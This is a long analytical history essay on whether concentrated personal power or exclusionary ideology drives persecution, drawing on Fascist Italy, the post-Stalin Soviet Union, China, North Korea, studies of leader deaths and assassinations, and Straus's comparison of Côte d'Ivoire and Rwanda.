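Michele Sarfatti, the historian who did most to overturn De Felice's account, sees a steady escalation instead of a sudden turn. He describes attacks on Jewish equality from 1922 to 1936, Jewish rights from 1936 to 1943, and Jewish lives from 1943 to 1945. EHRI lists both him and Enzo Collotti among the historians who have looked for the roots of the racial laws in Italy's own past.

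The documents from 1938 support Sarfatti's account of Mussolini's personal role. Mussolini told colleagues that he had "practically dictated" the July manifesto, and decades later a researcher found a letter from one of the anthropologists involved that confirms it. De Felice had thought the laws hasty and slipshod, but Sarfatti traced the drafts and found that Mussolini had made them harsher as he went.

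This is good evidence that Mussolini meant the laws seriously in 1938, but weaker evidence about 1922. Sarfatti does not argue that Mussolini planned the persecution in advance. A series of steps in one direction can look like a single process in hindsight, even if each step had its own cause.

Another explanation is that the laws were meant to change the rest of the population. The regime wanted a hard, disciplined "new man", and a campaign against an internal enemy might help create him. De Felice even said that Mussolini aimed the campaign more at Italians than at Jews. The French historian Marie-Anne Matard-Bonucci argues that the campaign was a political tool to speed up the move to a totalitarian state. If so, the persecution was partly a means of gaining more power, a milder version of what van der Maat describes in Rwanda.

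### Libya and Ethiopia

By 1938 the regime had killed far more Africans than it would kill Jews. To defeat a rebellion in eastern Libya in the early 1930s, the army forced about 100,000 people into camps, where tens of thousands died of hunger and disease. Italian aircraft dropped poison gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. After an attempt to kill the viceroy in February 1937, soldiers and Fascist militiamen killed thousands of civilians in Addis Ababa within days.

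Exclusion was therefore part of Fascist rule well before the racial laws, but Jews were not yet its main target. A researcher coding whether Italy had an exclusionary ideology in 1931 would answer no based on Jung's circle and yes based on the Libyan camps.

Some historians believe that racial policy moved from Africa to Italy. In April 1937 the government made it a crime for an Italian to live as a couple with an African subject, punishable by up to five years in prison. The decree of November 1938 applied the same concern with mixed blood to marriage in Italy. Capristo and Ialongo describe work by Giorgio Fabre and Roberto Maiocchi that connects the two kinds of racism. Fabre does so through Mussolini's censorship of books and newspapers, and Maiocchi through the scientists who supplied arguments against both Africans and Jews.

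The sequence of laws supports the colonial explanation, but an empire was not enough by itself to produce racial laws at home. Britain and France ruled much larger empires on racial lines, and neither passed racial laws against its Jewish citizens at home in the 1930s. France did so in October 1940, three months after its parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain. This fits the idea that colonial racism is more likely to spread to citizens when nobody can block it, although France had also just lost a war to Germany.

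Italy's colonial brutality began before the dictatorship. The country had a working parliament when it invaded Libya in 1911, and Italian troops shot civilians and deported thousands to prison islands. As in the French Congo, a parliament gave little protection to people it did not represent.

### The king, the Church and the Grand Council

Mussolini's power was less complete than Hitler's. The king could legally dismiss him, the army swore loyalty to the king, and the Church had its own schools and newspapers. The Grand Council of Fascism, a body of senior party leaders, also had a constitutional role.

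Neither King Victor Emmanuel III nor Pope Pius XI stopped the racial laws. The king signed them. The pope condemned racism in general terms, but his formal protest to Mussolini and the king was about the marriage ban, which broke the state's 1929 agreement with the Church by refusing to recognise some Catholic marriages. Capristo and Ialongo describe a study of two Jesuit journals, one Italian and one American. Both journals followed the pope in rejecting racism, but neither rejected every form of antisemitism.

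On 6 October 1938, the Grand Council approved a declaration on race. Italo Balbo, one of the best-known Fascist leaders, objected to the anti-Jewish policy, and the declaration promised broad exemptions. The decree issued six weeks later was much more restrictive. Mussolini could get the Council's approval and then ignore the part that limited him.

The nine senators of Jewish origin kept their seats after the racial laws because the king had appointed them for life. But the Senate stopped sending them its papers, and its ushers reportedly had instructions to discourage them from coming in.

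Five years later the same institutions removed Mussolini in a day. The Allies had landed in Sicily and bombed Rome. Early on 25 July 1943 the Grand Council voted 19 to 8, with one abstention, for a motion asking the king to take back command of the armed forces. The vote gave the king the political justification he wanted, though it did not bind him. That afternoon he dismissed Mussolini and had him arrested.

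Mussolini had the power he did in 1938 partly because people who could have stopped him chose not to. They acted when a lost war threatened the monarchy and their own positions, not because of the fate of the Jews. The new government left the racial laws in force until January 1944.

The murder of Italian Jews began when Mussolini's own power was weakest. After Italy surrendered in September 1943, the German army occupied the north and centre and put him in charge of a puppet state. The Germans and their Italian collaborators deported 8,626 Jews from Italy and the islands of Rhodes and Kos, and only 837 returned. Italian police made about half of the arrests without German participation. According to EHRI, the arrests were quick largely because Italian officials had compiled lists of Jews since 1938. Mussolini had not adopted extermination as a policy while he ruled independently, but his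 laws made it easier for a more murderous regime to carry it out.

### What a supporter could have known

Ettore Ovazza, a Jewish Fascist from Turin, helped found a newspaper in 1934 to prove that Jews could be loyal to the regime. He had reasonable grounds for confidence at the time, since the Fascists had governed for twelve years, the finance minister was Jewish, and Mussolini had given public assurances. He lost his civil rights in 1938. In October 1943 SS men murdered him and his family near Lake Maggiore.

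A ruler's declarations on taking power may be a poor guide to whom he will later exclude. An elected prime minister who turned on a minority after a decade would have to persuade a cabinet and a parliament, and would face hostile newspapers and another election. Mussolini controlled the press and had abolished the opposition, so a change in his views or interests could become law in a few months. He could turn on a minority without becoming more hateful, simply because he no longer found tolerance useful.

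Mussolini's private conduct was a better guide to his policy toward Jews than his speeches were. Sarfatti compared memoirs and letters by Italian Jews and found that the racial laws took many completely by surprise, while others, including some in senior positions, had seen the danger coming. The warning signs were mostly appointments that Jews no longer received. Dictators can hide such decisions for a long time, as Mussolini did.

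Hitler's early writings accurately predicted whom he would target, so a ruler's declared beliefs are some evidence of what he will do. The German and Italian cases suggest that open hatred is a serious warning, but that tolerance is weak reassurance if nobody can hold the ruler to it.

### Why Italy cannot settle the question

Mussolini did not win power on a programme of persecuting Jews, and his Jewish supporters did not join a movement that had one. This order of events rules out the explanation that the movement selected leaders for their antisemitism. But his movement was violent and nationalist and despised its opponents. Such a movement may attract leaders who find it easy to exclude people, whoever the victims are, so selection could have worked through that trait.

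The fact that dictatorship came before the racial laws also does not show that it caused them. Between 1935 and 1938, Italy conquered Ethiopia, faced international sanctions, fought in Spain and moved closer to Germany. Any of these could have produced the laws, and dictatorship may have contributed to all of them. We cannot isolate the effect of dictatorship because we cannot observe Italy going through the same years with a free parliament.

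Other countries provide only rough comparisons. Hungary's parliament, which still included opposition parties, passed a law limiting Jewish employment in May 1938, before Italy acted. António Salazar ruled Portugal as a dictator from 1932 to 1968 and never passed racial laws against Portuguese Jews. These cases suggest that such laws did not require a dictatorship as complete as Mussolini's and that dictatorship alone was not enough to produce them. But both countries differed from Italy in too many ways for the comparison to show how much dictatorship increased the risk. Italy also attracts attention because Mussolini changed course, so a fair estimate of that risk would have to include the dictators who never did.

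We also cannot know what Mussolini would have thought of Jews in 1938 if he had remained a newspaper editor instead of taking power in 1922. Experiments that assign power at random can test how it affects ordinary people, but only on a tiny scale. His removal does little to separate the effects of power from those of ideology, because it came with a lost war and a foreign occupation. When a dictator dies in peacetime, more of the surrounding conditions stay the same.

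## The Soviet Union after Stalin's death

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, after more than twenty years as the unchallenged ruler of the Soviet Union. The Communist Party stayed in power, Marxism-Leninism remained the official doctrine, and the new leaders had all served Stalin for years, but power was less concentrated in one person. Georgy Malenkov led the government, Lavrentiy Beria ran the police and Nikita Khrushchev soon headed the party, and none of them could give the others orders. If the doctrine had caused the persecution under Stalin regardless of who held power, the persecution should have continued much as before.

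### The amnesty of March 1953

In January 1953, Soviet newspapers accused a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders on behalf of foreign spies. Soon after Stalin's death, Beria closed this case, known as the Doctors' Plot. He also closed the Mingrelian affair, a purge in Georgia that had threatened him. In early April the government announced that the doctors were innocent and that interrogators had forced them to confess.

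On 26 March Beria also proposed an amnesty for prisoners in the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, and the press published the decree the next day. It freed people with sentences of up to five years, pregnant women, mothers of young children and minors, and it halved many longer sentences. The Hoover Institution puts the releases over the next three months at about 1.5 million. Stibbe and McDermott report that the number of prisoners fell from around 2.5 million to 1.3 million in that time, so the true figure was probably nearer 1.2 million.

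| Start of year | People in Soviet camps, colonies and prisons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 1,736,000 |
| 1946 | 1,356,000 |
| 1947 | 1,997,000 |
| 1950 | 2,760,000 |
| 1953 | 2,625,000 |
| 1954 | 1,474,000 |
| 1955 | 1,174,000 |
| 1956 | 925,000 |
| 1957 | 947,000 |
| 1958 | 841,000 |
| 1959 | 1,024,000 |
| 1960 | 654,000 |

The total had fallen by only 5% between 1950 and 1953, so the 44% drop during 1953 did not continue an earlier trend. But Stalin had also released prisoners on a large scale. Alexopoulos (2004), in *Amnesty 1945*, describes his camps as a revolving door and notes that his 1945 amnesty freed over half a million people. By the start of 1947, the camps and prisons held more people than before that amnesty. After 1953 the numbers rose in some years but never came close to the old level, and by 1960 they were a quarter of it. The state therefore made its lasting break with Stalin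 less by releasing prisoners than by not refilling the camps.

### Political prisoners and deported peoples

The amnesty is weak evidence that the moral circle grew, because it left out most of the people the state regarded as enemies. Most political prisoners had long sentences and stayed in the camps. Some rebelled at Norilsk in 1953, Steplag in 1954 and Kolyma in 1955, and the authorities put down mutinies with much bloodshed, according to the Platform of European Memory and Conscience. Michigan State University's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* describes a party commission that began reviewing forced confessions in May 1954 and led to the release of several thousand political prisoners, though many had to live in exile in remote regions. Other reviews and amnesties followed, and by the start of 1956 the number of political prisoners had dropped from about half a million to a little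 over 100,000.

On 25 February 1956 Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had ordered the torture and execution of loyal communists. He attacked the label "enemy of the people", which had allowed Stalin to destroy anyone without proof. He also condemned the wartime deportation of whole peoples, naming the Karachai, Kalmyks, Chechens, Ingush and Balkars. But he did not criticise the forced collectivisation of farms, which had led to the famine of the early 1930s, and he presented the terror as Stalin's betrayal of Lenin. The state cleared the names of former prisoners much faster after the speech, although most releases came before it.

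The deportations were a clear case of moral contraction. In February 1944 the secret police put nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush on trains to Central Asia, including the families of soldiers at the front. Stibbe and McDermott cite an estimate that close to three million people were in banishment across the country around the time of Stalin's death. In January 1957 the government restored the territories of the five peoples Khrushchev had named and began to let them go home. It did neither for the Crimean Tatars, the Volga Germans or the Meskhetian Turks, whom he had not mentioned. Most Crimean Tatars could not return until the late 1980s.

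Executions, by contrast, fell mostly before Stalin's death. FPRI's *GULAG* (2016), a teaching text from an American think tank, reports that the state shot 786,098 people for counter-revolutionary and other state crimes between 1931 and 1953. About 680,000 of them died in 1937 and 1938. By 1951 and 1952 the state was shooting around 1,600 people a year, and after 1953 political executions became rare. Stalin was at least as powerful during most of this decline as he had been in 1937, so the break-up of personal power in 1953 explains little of it.

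Much repression continued after Stalin died. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and fired on striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962. Khrushchev's government closed thousands of churches, and the courts kept imprisoning people for criticising the state. The last camp for political prisoners, Perm-36, closed in 1987.

### Fear among the successors

Stalin's death changed three things at once. An exceptionally suspicious man was gone, his colleagues no longer had to fear that he would have them shot, and nobody inherited his control over the police and the party. Historians cannot test the effect of each change separately. The changes were also linked, because Stalin's colleagues feared him for how much he controlled.

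A change of heart is the least likely explanation for what followed. Beria had organised the deportation of the Chechens, Molotov had signed hundreds of lists of people to be shot, and Khrushchev had carried out purges in Moscow and Ukraine. They are unlikely to have formed new convictions about the value of human life in three weeks.

Stalin's successors had good reason to fear whoever might become the next Stalin. In the autumn of 1952 he had denounced Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, two of his oldest colleagues, before the party's Central Committee. After his death, Beria's job made him the most dangerous of them, so the others arrested him in June 1953, had him shot in December and placed the security police under closer party control. Later losers fared much better. Letting them survive benefited any leader who might lose a future power struggle. After Khrushchev defeated Molotov and Malenkov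 in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to manage a power station. When Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him in 1964, he received a pension.

Mutual fear explains why the leaders restrained themselves toward one another better than it explains why they released ordinary people, since letting petty thieves and exiled Chechens go home did not make ministers safer. Protecting ordinary people may have helped ministers indirectly, because a police force that cannot torture a shepherd into a false confession will find it harder to torture a minister. But other motives probably mattered more. *Dissidents*, an online exhibit on the Gulag, attributes the amnesty to the new leaders' belief that forced labour was wasteful, and says the camp uprisings contributed to further cuts. Hardy, in *The Gulag after Stalin*, argues that the penal reforms of the 1950s were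 a serious attempt to turn the camps into humane places of re-education. Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*, describes resistance inside the government, where the security police opposed the supporters of rehabilitation.

Some of the successors may also have disliked the terror for years without daring to object. In proposing the amnesty, Beria wrote that only about 220,000 of the 2.5 million prisoners were especially dangerous, and he must have had some idea of this while Stalin was alive. If so, policy could change in 1953 without anyone's beliefs changing. Stalin's beliefs had been policy because nobody could contradict him, and after his death milder opinions could have some influence. It would then be hard to say whether Stalin's power or his beliefs caused the terror.

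Soviet doctrine changed more than the party's name and textbooks suggest. Stalin had taught that class struggle becomes fiercer as socialism advances, which justified an endless search for hidden enemies. Khrushchev rejected this idea in 1956. A coding like Harff's would probably classify the Soviet Union as strictly Marxist-Leninist before and after that year, even though the part of the doctrine that officials used to decide whom to persecute had changed. This change came three years after personal power had shrunk, so in this case the shift in ideology seems to have followed the shift in power.

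### China in 1976 and North Korea in 1994

| | Personal power | Official doctrine | Treatment of excluded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union after 1953 | Shared among several leaders | Mostly unchanged | Many releases, and some deported peoples return |
| China after 1976 | Reduced | Party rule stays, but economic doctrine changes | Most class labels end |
| North Korea after 1994 | Passes to the ruler's son | Mostly unchanged | Political camps and inherited status continue |

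Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and within a month his colleagues had arrested his widow and her closest allies. Under Mao, the state had classed millions of people as landlords or rich peasants, and their children inherited the stigma. In January 1979 the party removed these labels from most of the people who still had them. It also cleared most of the roughly half a million people it had condemned as "rightists" in the late 1950s. Deng Xiaoping, the new dominant leader, had helped run that campaign, so in China too, a participant in the persecution later helped to undo it. But Deng had also been a victim, since Mao had purged him twice in the previous decade.

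China is a less clear comparison than the Soviet Union because the party abandoned much of Mao's economic programme soon after his death, so both power and doctrine changed. Deng's government also remained coercive. It enforced strict birth limits, sometimes by compulsory abortion, and in 1989 the army killed at least hundreds of protesters in Beijing.

In North Korea, Kim Il Sung died in July 1994 and his son Kim Jong Il took over. The state kept its political prison camps and continued to rank families by their supposed loyalty, a status that children inherit. A new ruler was evidently not enough to bring reform while personal power stayed intact. But dictators who pick their heirs usually pick someone like themselves, and this succession changed less than it might appear to have. Kim Jong Il had been his father's chosen successor for some twenty years and already ran much of the government.

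The three cases fit the idea that persecution eases when personal power breaks up. All three depended on a death, which would not happen under a ruler who did not have to die or share power. But three cases are very few, and the Soviet and Chinese cases, like Mussolini's Italy, attract attention partly because so much changed.

### Fifty-seven deaths by chance

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied every usable case instead of picking memorable ones. In data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, they found 57 who had died in office from illness or an accident and whose countries had suitable economic data. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so it is close to random. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

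Growth is so erratic that the two averages will differ even if leaders have no effect. If annual growth typically varies by σ percentage points, the difference between two independent five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. In these countries σ was about 6, which gives a variance of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 3.8 points. So a country's average growth rate could easily shift by four points after a leader's death by chance alone. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by the variance they expected for that country and averaged the results. This average, which they call *J*, should be about 1 if leaders do not matter.

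*J* was 1.31 for all 57 deaths, 1.62 for the 29 autocrats (*p* = .02) and 1.00 for the 22 leaders of democracies. The estimate based on the figure for autocrats is that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to growth. The effect was very strong for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, with no clear effect for the 15 in countries with parties.

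On average, growth after a leader's death was almost the same as before, because gains in some countries roughly offset losses in others. The result therefore means that autocrats differ more in their effects, not that they are worse. Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt by checking whether growth improved more after the death of a long-serving leader. They found no such pattern. This does not support the idea that rulers get steadily worse, though growth is a poor measure of corruption and an even poorer one of concern for others.

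The sample includes Mao but not Stalin or Kim Il Sung. The distinction between autocracies with and without parties would not have helped much with Stalin anyway, because he and Khrushchev both ruled through the Communist Party, but the party was able to remove only Khrushchev.

### Two challenges to the growth result

Berry and Fowler (*Leadership or luck?*, 2021) point out that an unexpected death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. Growth would then change even if every leader were equally able, and the Jones and Olken test would wrongly attribute the change to differences between leaders. Berry and Fowler's test uses all leaders, not just those who died. They measure how well the leaders' terms account for changes in growth, then shuffle the order of the leaders within each country a thousand times and check how often the shuffled terms do as well.

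Using data from 1876 to 2010, Berry and Fowler found an effect about as large as the original. The evidence was strongest in the 89 countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy (*p* = .006), borderline in the 29 that had always been autocracies (*p* = .053) and absent in the 35 that had always been democracies (*p* = .51). They suggest that elections may produce leaders of more similar quality. If so, how leaders are selected could explain the difference between regimes even if courts and parliaments had no effect, and the result would partly reflect who gains power, not only the limits on it.

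In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) accept that leaders matter on average, but ask which individual leaders mattered. Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, 602 had no effect on growth that they could distinguish from zero. Autocrats were no more common among the remaining 44 than in the whole sample. Leader quality varied somewhat more in autocracies (a standard deviation of 1.35 points against 1.04), but the difference was not statistically significant. Even Deng's contribution was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under other leaders. If economists cannot identify Deng's effect with decades of annual figures, a historian should be careful about saying how much of the change after 1953 was due to Stalin's absence in particular.

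### Assassins who hit and missed

Assassination attempts are more likely in a crisis, but whether they kill the leader is largely luck. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) found reports of 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875. In 251 of these, the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Before the attacks, the countries where the leader died looked much like those where the leader survived. Of the eight characteristics compared, only population clearly differed.

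When an assassination attempt killed an autocrat, a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely than when he survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions. Some of the effect may come from failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives may crack down, but Jones and Olken's more tentative estimates suggest that most of it comes from the deaths. They also found that autocrats' deaths from natural causes or accidents led to much less institutional change, and only in the most extreme autocracies.

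| Study | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken on natural deaths and accidents (*J*; 1 means no effect on growth) | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Berry and Fowler on all leaders (*p*-value for any effect on growth) | .053 | .51 |
| Easterly and Pennings on all leaders (spread of leaders' effects on growth) | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
| Jones and Olken on assassinations (effect of the leader's death on institutions) | Move to democracy 13 points likelier | No change |

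Neither growth nor democracy measures the moral circle. South Africa grew quickly in the 1960s while it tightened apartheid. Myanmar held its freest election in decades in 2015, and two years later its army drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Jones and Olken's 2005 study also examined armed conflict and found no unusual change after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that it could easily have missed one. A study of how states treated minorities after successful and failed assassination attempts would be much more relevant. With only 59 deaths, though, it would probably include very few leaders who were persecuting a particular group when they were attacked.

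### "No Hitler, no Holocaust"

One of the failed assassination attempts took place in a Munich beer hall on 8 November 1939. Georg Elser, a carpenter, had hidden a time bomb in a pillar behind the spot where Hitler was due to speak. Bad weather forced Hitler to take a train to Berlin instead of flying, so he left early. The bomb exploded 13 minutes later and killed eight people.

In his 1984 essay *No Hitler, No Holocaust*, Milton Himmelfarb argued that the murder of the European Jews happened because Hitler wanted it. Antisemitism had been common in Europe for centuries, he reasoned, and had not led anyone else to attempt extermination. It is easier to think about this claim by imagining that Elser's bomb had killed Hitler in November 1939, because that requires only a small change to history. By then German forces had already murdered thousands of Jews in Poland, but the systematic killing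 of all Jews within reach began in 1941. If it would not have begun under Hitler's successor, then Hitler was necessary for it. Imagining his death in the First World War is less useful, because that also removes his party's rise to power and perhaps the dictatorship.

Not everyone accepts that Hitler was necessary. Historians such as Hans Mommsen put more weight on rival officials who tried to outdo one another with ever more radical policies, and those officials would still have been in their posts if the bomb had killed him. Jones and Olken's averages cannot settle this, since a pattern across dozens of countries is compatible with almost any outcome in one of them.

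Even if Himmelfarb is right, the argument does not separate belief from power, because Hitler had both. Whether his death would have removed his beliefs from government, broken up his power, or both depends on the succession. He had named Hermann Göring as his heir two months earlier. If Göring had taken over all of Hitler's power, as Kim Jong Il did with his father's, and had not pursued extermination, the difference would have been Hitler's beliefs. If Göring, Himmler and the generals had instead spent the next few years watching one another, as Stalin's heirs did, the break-up of power could have prevented extermination without anyone becoming less antisemitic. Historians can argue about which succession was more likely, but they cannot observe either. Comparing real countries whose rulers had similar power but had promoted different ideas of who belonged to the nation at least avoids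 guessing what a successor would have done.

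## Côte d'Ivoire and Rwanda: similar crises, different national ideologies

In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2015) asked why governments committed genocide in Rwanda and in Sudan's Darfur region but not in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali or Senegal, whose governments also fought rebels from a distinct ethnic or regional group. His main answer was that ideas about whom the state belonged to differed among these countries.

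Côte d'Ivoire is the most useful of the five cases for separating power from ideology. Félix Houphouët-Boigny dominated the country for 33 years while promoting a fairly inclusive idea of the nation. Exclusion grew mostly after his death, when several politicians were competing to succeed him.

### How Straus chose the five countries

In *Killing Campaigns*, Straus describes his method as learning from "negative cases", where existing theories would predict genocide but none occurred. He had already argued in *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) that scholars neglected these cases and the forces that restrain violence.

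All five countries are African and became independent between 1956 and 1962. Each had an armed conflict that people saw partly in ethnic, racial or religious terms. Cunningham (2017) points out in a review of *Making and Unmaking Nations* that keeping to one continent holds some other conditions roughly constant. The countries still differed in wealth, rebel strength and the number of foreign troops.

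| Conflict | National idea, according to Straus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1990–94 | The state belongs to the Hutu, who freed it from Tutsi rule | Genocide |
| Darfur in Sudan, from 2003 | Sudan is an Arab and Islamic nation | Genocide |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–11 | The nation has many peoples, who settle disputes by dialogue | Killings, but no genocide |
| Northern Mali, from 1990 | Dialogue is the way to settle political disputes | Killings, but no genocide |
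| Casamance in Senegal, from 1982 | The nation is pluralist | Killings, but no genocide |

Straus calls these ideas founding narratives. A government facing a rebellion can bargain with the rebels, fight them or terrorise the villages that feed them. These responses aim to change what people do, whereas genocide aims to eliminate a group. Straus thinks leaders consider genocide only when they believe they face a grave and immediate threat, and even then most choose something else. Leaders choose genocide if the founding narrative treats the nation as only part of the population and a particular group outside it as the source of the danger. If the narrative includes the rebels' group, leaders can more easily see the rebels as citizens with a grievance, and a massacre is harder to justify to colleagues.

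According to another review of *Making and Unmaking Nations* (Turner, 2018), Straus argues that besides ideology, leaders need agreement among the elite, cooperation from local officials and compliance from the public. Resistance at any of these levels can stop the violence from spreading.

Straus also credits economic structures that give leaders a reason to limit violence. Côte d'Ivoire depended on cocoa and coffee, and many of the growers were northerners or immigrants, so killing or expelling them would have ruined the government's main source of income. With the geographer Tom Bassett, he argued that regional organisations were central to managing the crisis that followed the 2010 election. These additions make his account more believable but harder to test, because when a country with several restraints avoids genocide, it is hard to tell which one mattered.

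### Thirty-three years under Houphouët-Boigny

Houphouët-Boigny, a planter and doctor from the Baoulé people of central Côte d'Ivoire, was president from independence in 1960 until his death in December 1993. His party was the only legal one until 1990. Country Studies' *Internal Dissent and Further Consolidation of Power*, from the US Library of Congress, describes how he cut the armed forces from 5,300 men to 3,500, divided internal security among seven bodies and took sole control of senior military promotions. In 1975 he won re-election with nearly 100% of the vote.

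He used this position to include a wide range of people. He gave cabinet posts to members of all the major ethnic groups and brought traditional leaders into local government. He welcomed foreign workers, and immigrants eventually made up about 26% of the population, according to Human Rights Watch's *General Background on the Military-Political Crisis in Côte d'Ivoire*. West African immigrants could vote until 1990. *Building a national ideal of peace* describes how he presented himself as "the apostle of peace" and promoted peace as a national ideal through speeches and symbols.

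The inclusion was uneven. Houphouët-Boigny relied on a coalition of groups from the north and centre, and many people in the south and west felt shut out. One of his seven security bodies was a party militia of 3,000 men, nearly all Baoulé.

He was also harsh with opponents. In 1962 the government arrested more than 125 people over an alleged plot, tried them secretly in his home town and convicted 44. It announced another plot in 1963. When he released the last prisoners from that case in 1971, he virtually admitted the charges had been baseless. On one day in September 1969, police in Abidjan, the main city, arrested about 1,600 people who were demonstrating for jobs. Troops put down a separatist revolt by the Sanwi kingdom that December and a march on the town of Gagnoa by a leader of the Bété people in 1970. Bété activists later said the army had killed thousands of people around Gagnoa.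 Nobody has established a reliable figure, but if the true number was anywhere near that, he does not deserve his reputation for tolerance.

Houphouët-Boigny became no more accountable with age. In May 1991 soldiers raided a student dormitory, raped at least three young women and beat many other students. A government commission blamed the army chief, Robert Gueï, and recommended punishing him, but Houphouët-Boigny refused.

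This record is bad, but the state mistreated people who challenged the president. Unlike apartheid or the Italian racial laws, it did so without an official doctrine that northerners, Bété or immigrants did not belong. Côte d'Ivoire before 1993 is therefore one of the rare cases of concentrated power with little exclusionary ideology. A fair comparison of the two causes needs such cases for overlap, so that concentrated power can be observed both with and without that ideology.

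His beliefs may not have been the main reason for the inclusion. The plantations needed cheap labour, and he had good reason to know this from his own profession. He was also unusually safe. The historian Marco Wyss (2021) describes secret arrangements that put French forces in charge of protecting the president and his regime. A ruler protected by a foreign army can be generous to ethnic rivals with less risk. This protection also limited his power somewhat, since France could probably have withdrawn it if he had done something it could not tolerate.

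### Ivoirité

Cocoa prices collapsed in the late 1980s, and protests forced Houphouët-Boigny to legalise other parties in 1990. That year he beat Laurent Gbagbo with 82% of the vote. Immigrants' votes had hardly mattered while there was only one candidate, but now the opposition complained that immigrants favoured the president. Soon afterwards the government introduced residence cards for foreigners. Some exclusion of foreigners began while Houphouët-Boigny was still in office, as jobs became scarce and elections became competitive.

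After Félix Houphouët-Boigny died, his successor, Henri Konan Bédié, wanted to keep a former prime minister, Alassane Ouattara, out of the 1995 election. Ouattara was a Muslim with strong support in the north, and his opponents claimed he was really from Burkina Faso. A new electoral law required a candidate's parents to be Ivorian by birth. Bédié's supporters built a doctrine around this, *ivoirité* or "Ivorianness", which separated supposedly authentic Ivorians from everyone else. The main opposition parties boycotted the election, and Bédié won 96% of the vote. Amnesty International's *Côte d'Ivoire* (1996) described the repression of his opponents as systematic.

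The doctrine soon affected ordinary people as well as presidential candidates. A 1998 law reserved ownership of rural land for citizens, which threatened immigrants who had farmed their plots for decades. Police and officials were suspicious of people with northern names, so many citizens had trouble getting identity papers or passing roadblocks.

General Gueï took power in a coup in December 1999. Before the election of October 2000, the authorities disqualified 14 of the 19 candidates, including Ouattara and Bédié. When Gueï tried to ignore the result, protesters drove him out and Gbagbo became president. Ouattara's supporters demanded a new election, and the security forces shot many of them. On 27 October the bodies of 57 young men were found in a forest at Yopougon, outside Abidjan. Human Rights Watch's *The New Racism* links the massacre to the security forces. A former detainee told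 Human Rights Watch that police had made prisoners chant that Ouattara was Burkinabé.

In September 2002, rebels mostly from the north demanded new elections and an end to discrimination. They failed to capture Abidjan but soon held half the country.

| Period | Violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2000 | Presidential and parliamentary elections | Over 200 |
| September 2002–May 2003 | Civil war | Probably a few thousand |
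| March 2004 | Crackdown on an opposition march in Abidjan | At least 120 |
| November 2010–May 2011 | Gbagbo refuses to accept Ouattara's election victory | About 3,000 |

Both sides killed civilians. Government troops and Liberian mercenaries executed people because of their ethnicity, nationality or religion, while the rebels carried out massacres and used child soldiers. Although their side had suffered exclusion, fighters allied with Ouattara killed hundreds of people in the western town of Duékoué in March 2011, mostly from an ethnic group they associated with Gbagbo.

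Straus counts Côte d'Ivoire as a negative case because none of this became genocide. It is still a case of moral contraction, because within ten years the state went from letting immigrants vote to questioning whether millions of its own citizens were Ivorian.

### Rwanda under one party and then at war

Rwanda's national ideology was very different from the start. Belgium had ruled through a Tutsi monarchy and issued identity cards that recorded each person's ethnic group. Between 1959 and 1962, Hutu politicians overthrew the monarchy and won independence. The new state's official story was that the Hutu majority had freed itself from both colonial and Tutsi rule. Massacres during the next few years drove many Tutsi abroad.

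Juvénal Habyarimana, an army officer, seized power in 1973 and made his party the only legal one. His government kept the ethnic identity cards, used quotas to limit Tutsi to roughly a tenth of school places and public jobs, and excluded them almost entirely from the army command. But it organised no large massacres of Tutsi in its first 17 years, though dozens of the Hutu politicians it had overthrown died in prison.

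In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army led mainly by Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Habyarimana had to legalise other parties in 1991 and accept a coalition government under an opposition prime minister in 1992. Local officials and militias killed about 2,000 Tutsi between the invasion and early 1993. A peace agreement signed in August 1993 would have given the RPF a share of the government and the army.

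Habyarimana's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994. Responsibility is still disputed, though Straus blames the RPF. Killings of opposition politicians and Tutsi civilians began within hours. In about 100 days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and 800,000 Tutsi, around three-quarters of those living in Rwanda.

According to Cunningham, Straus shows convincingly that the leaders at first concentrated on fighting the RPF and developed the plan to wipe out the Tutsi over the following days. This contradicts the common view that hardliners had prepared the genocide for months and were waiting for an opportunity. On Straus's account, the founding narrative made genocide seem a reasonable response once the leaders were losing a war, but it did not contain a plan for genocide.

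The people making these decisions did not have secure power. Their president was dead, the RPF was advancing, and hardliners were still fighting Hutu moderates for control of the state. Van der Maat thinks the hardliners used the genocide as a weapon in that struggle.

### Power and inclusion moved in opposite directions

Dividing each country's history into two periods gives four combinations of power and national idea.

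| Period | Hold on power | National idea | Treatment of the main target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1960–90 | Dominant | Fairly inclusive | Northerners share in government, and immigrants can vote |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1993–2011 | Contested | Increasingly exclusionary | Northerners lose rights, and ethnic killings become common |
| Rwanda, 1973–90 | Dominant | Exclusionary | Tutsi face quotas, but no large massacres |
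| Rwanda, 1990–94 | Contested | Exclusionary and increasingly extreme | Massacres, then genocide |

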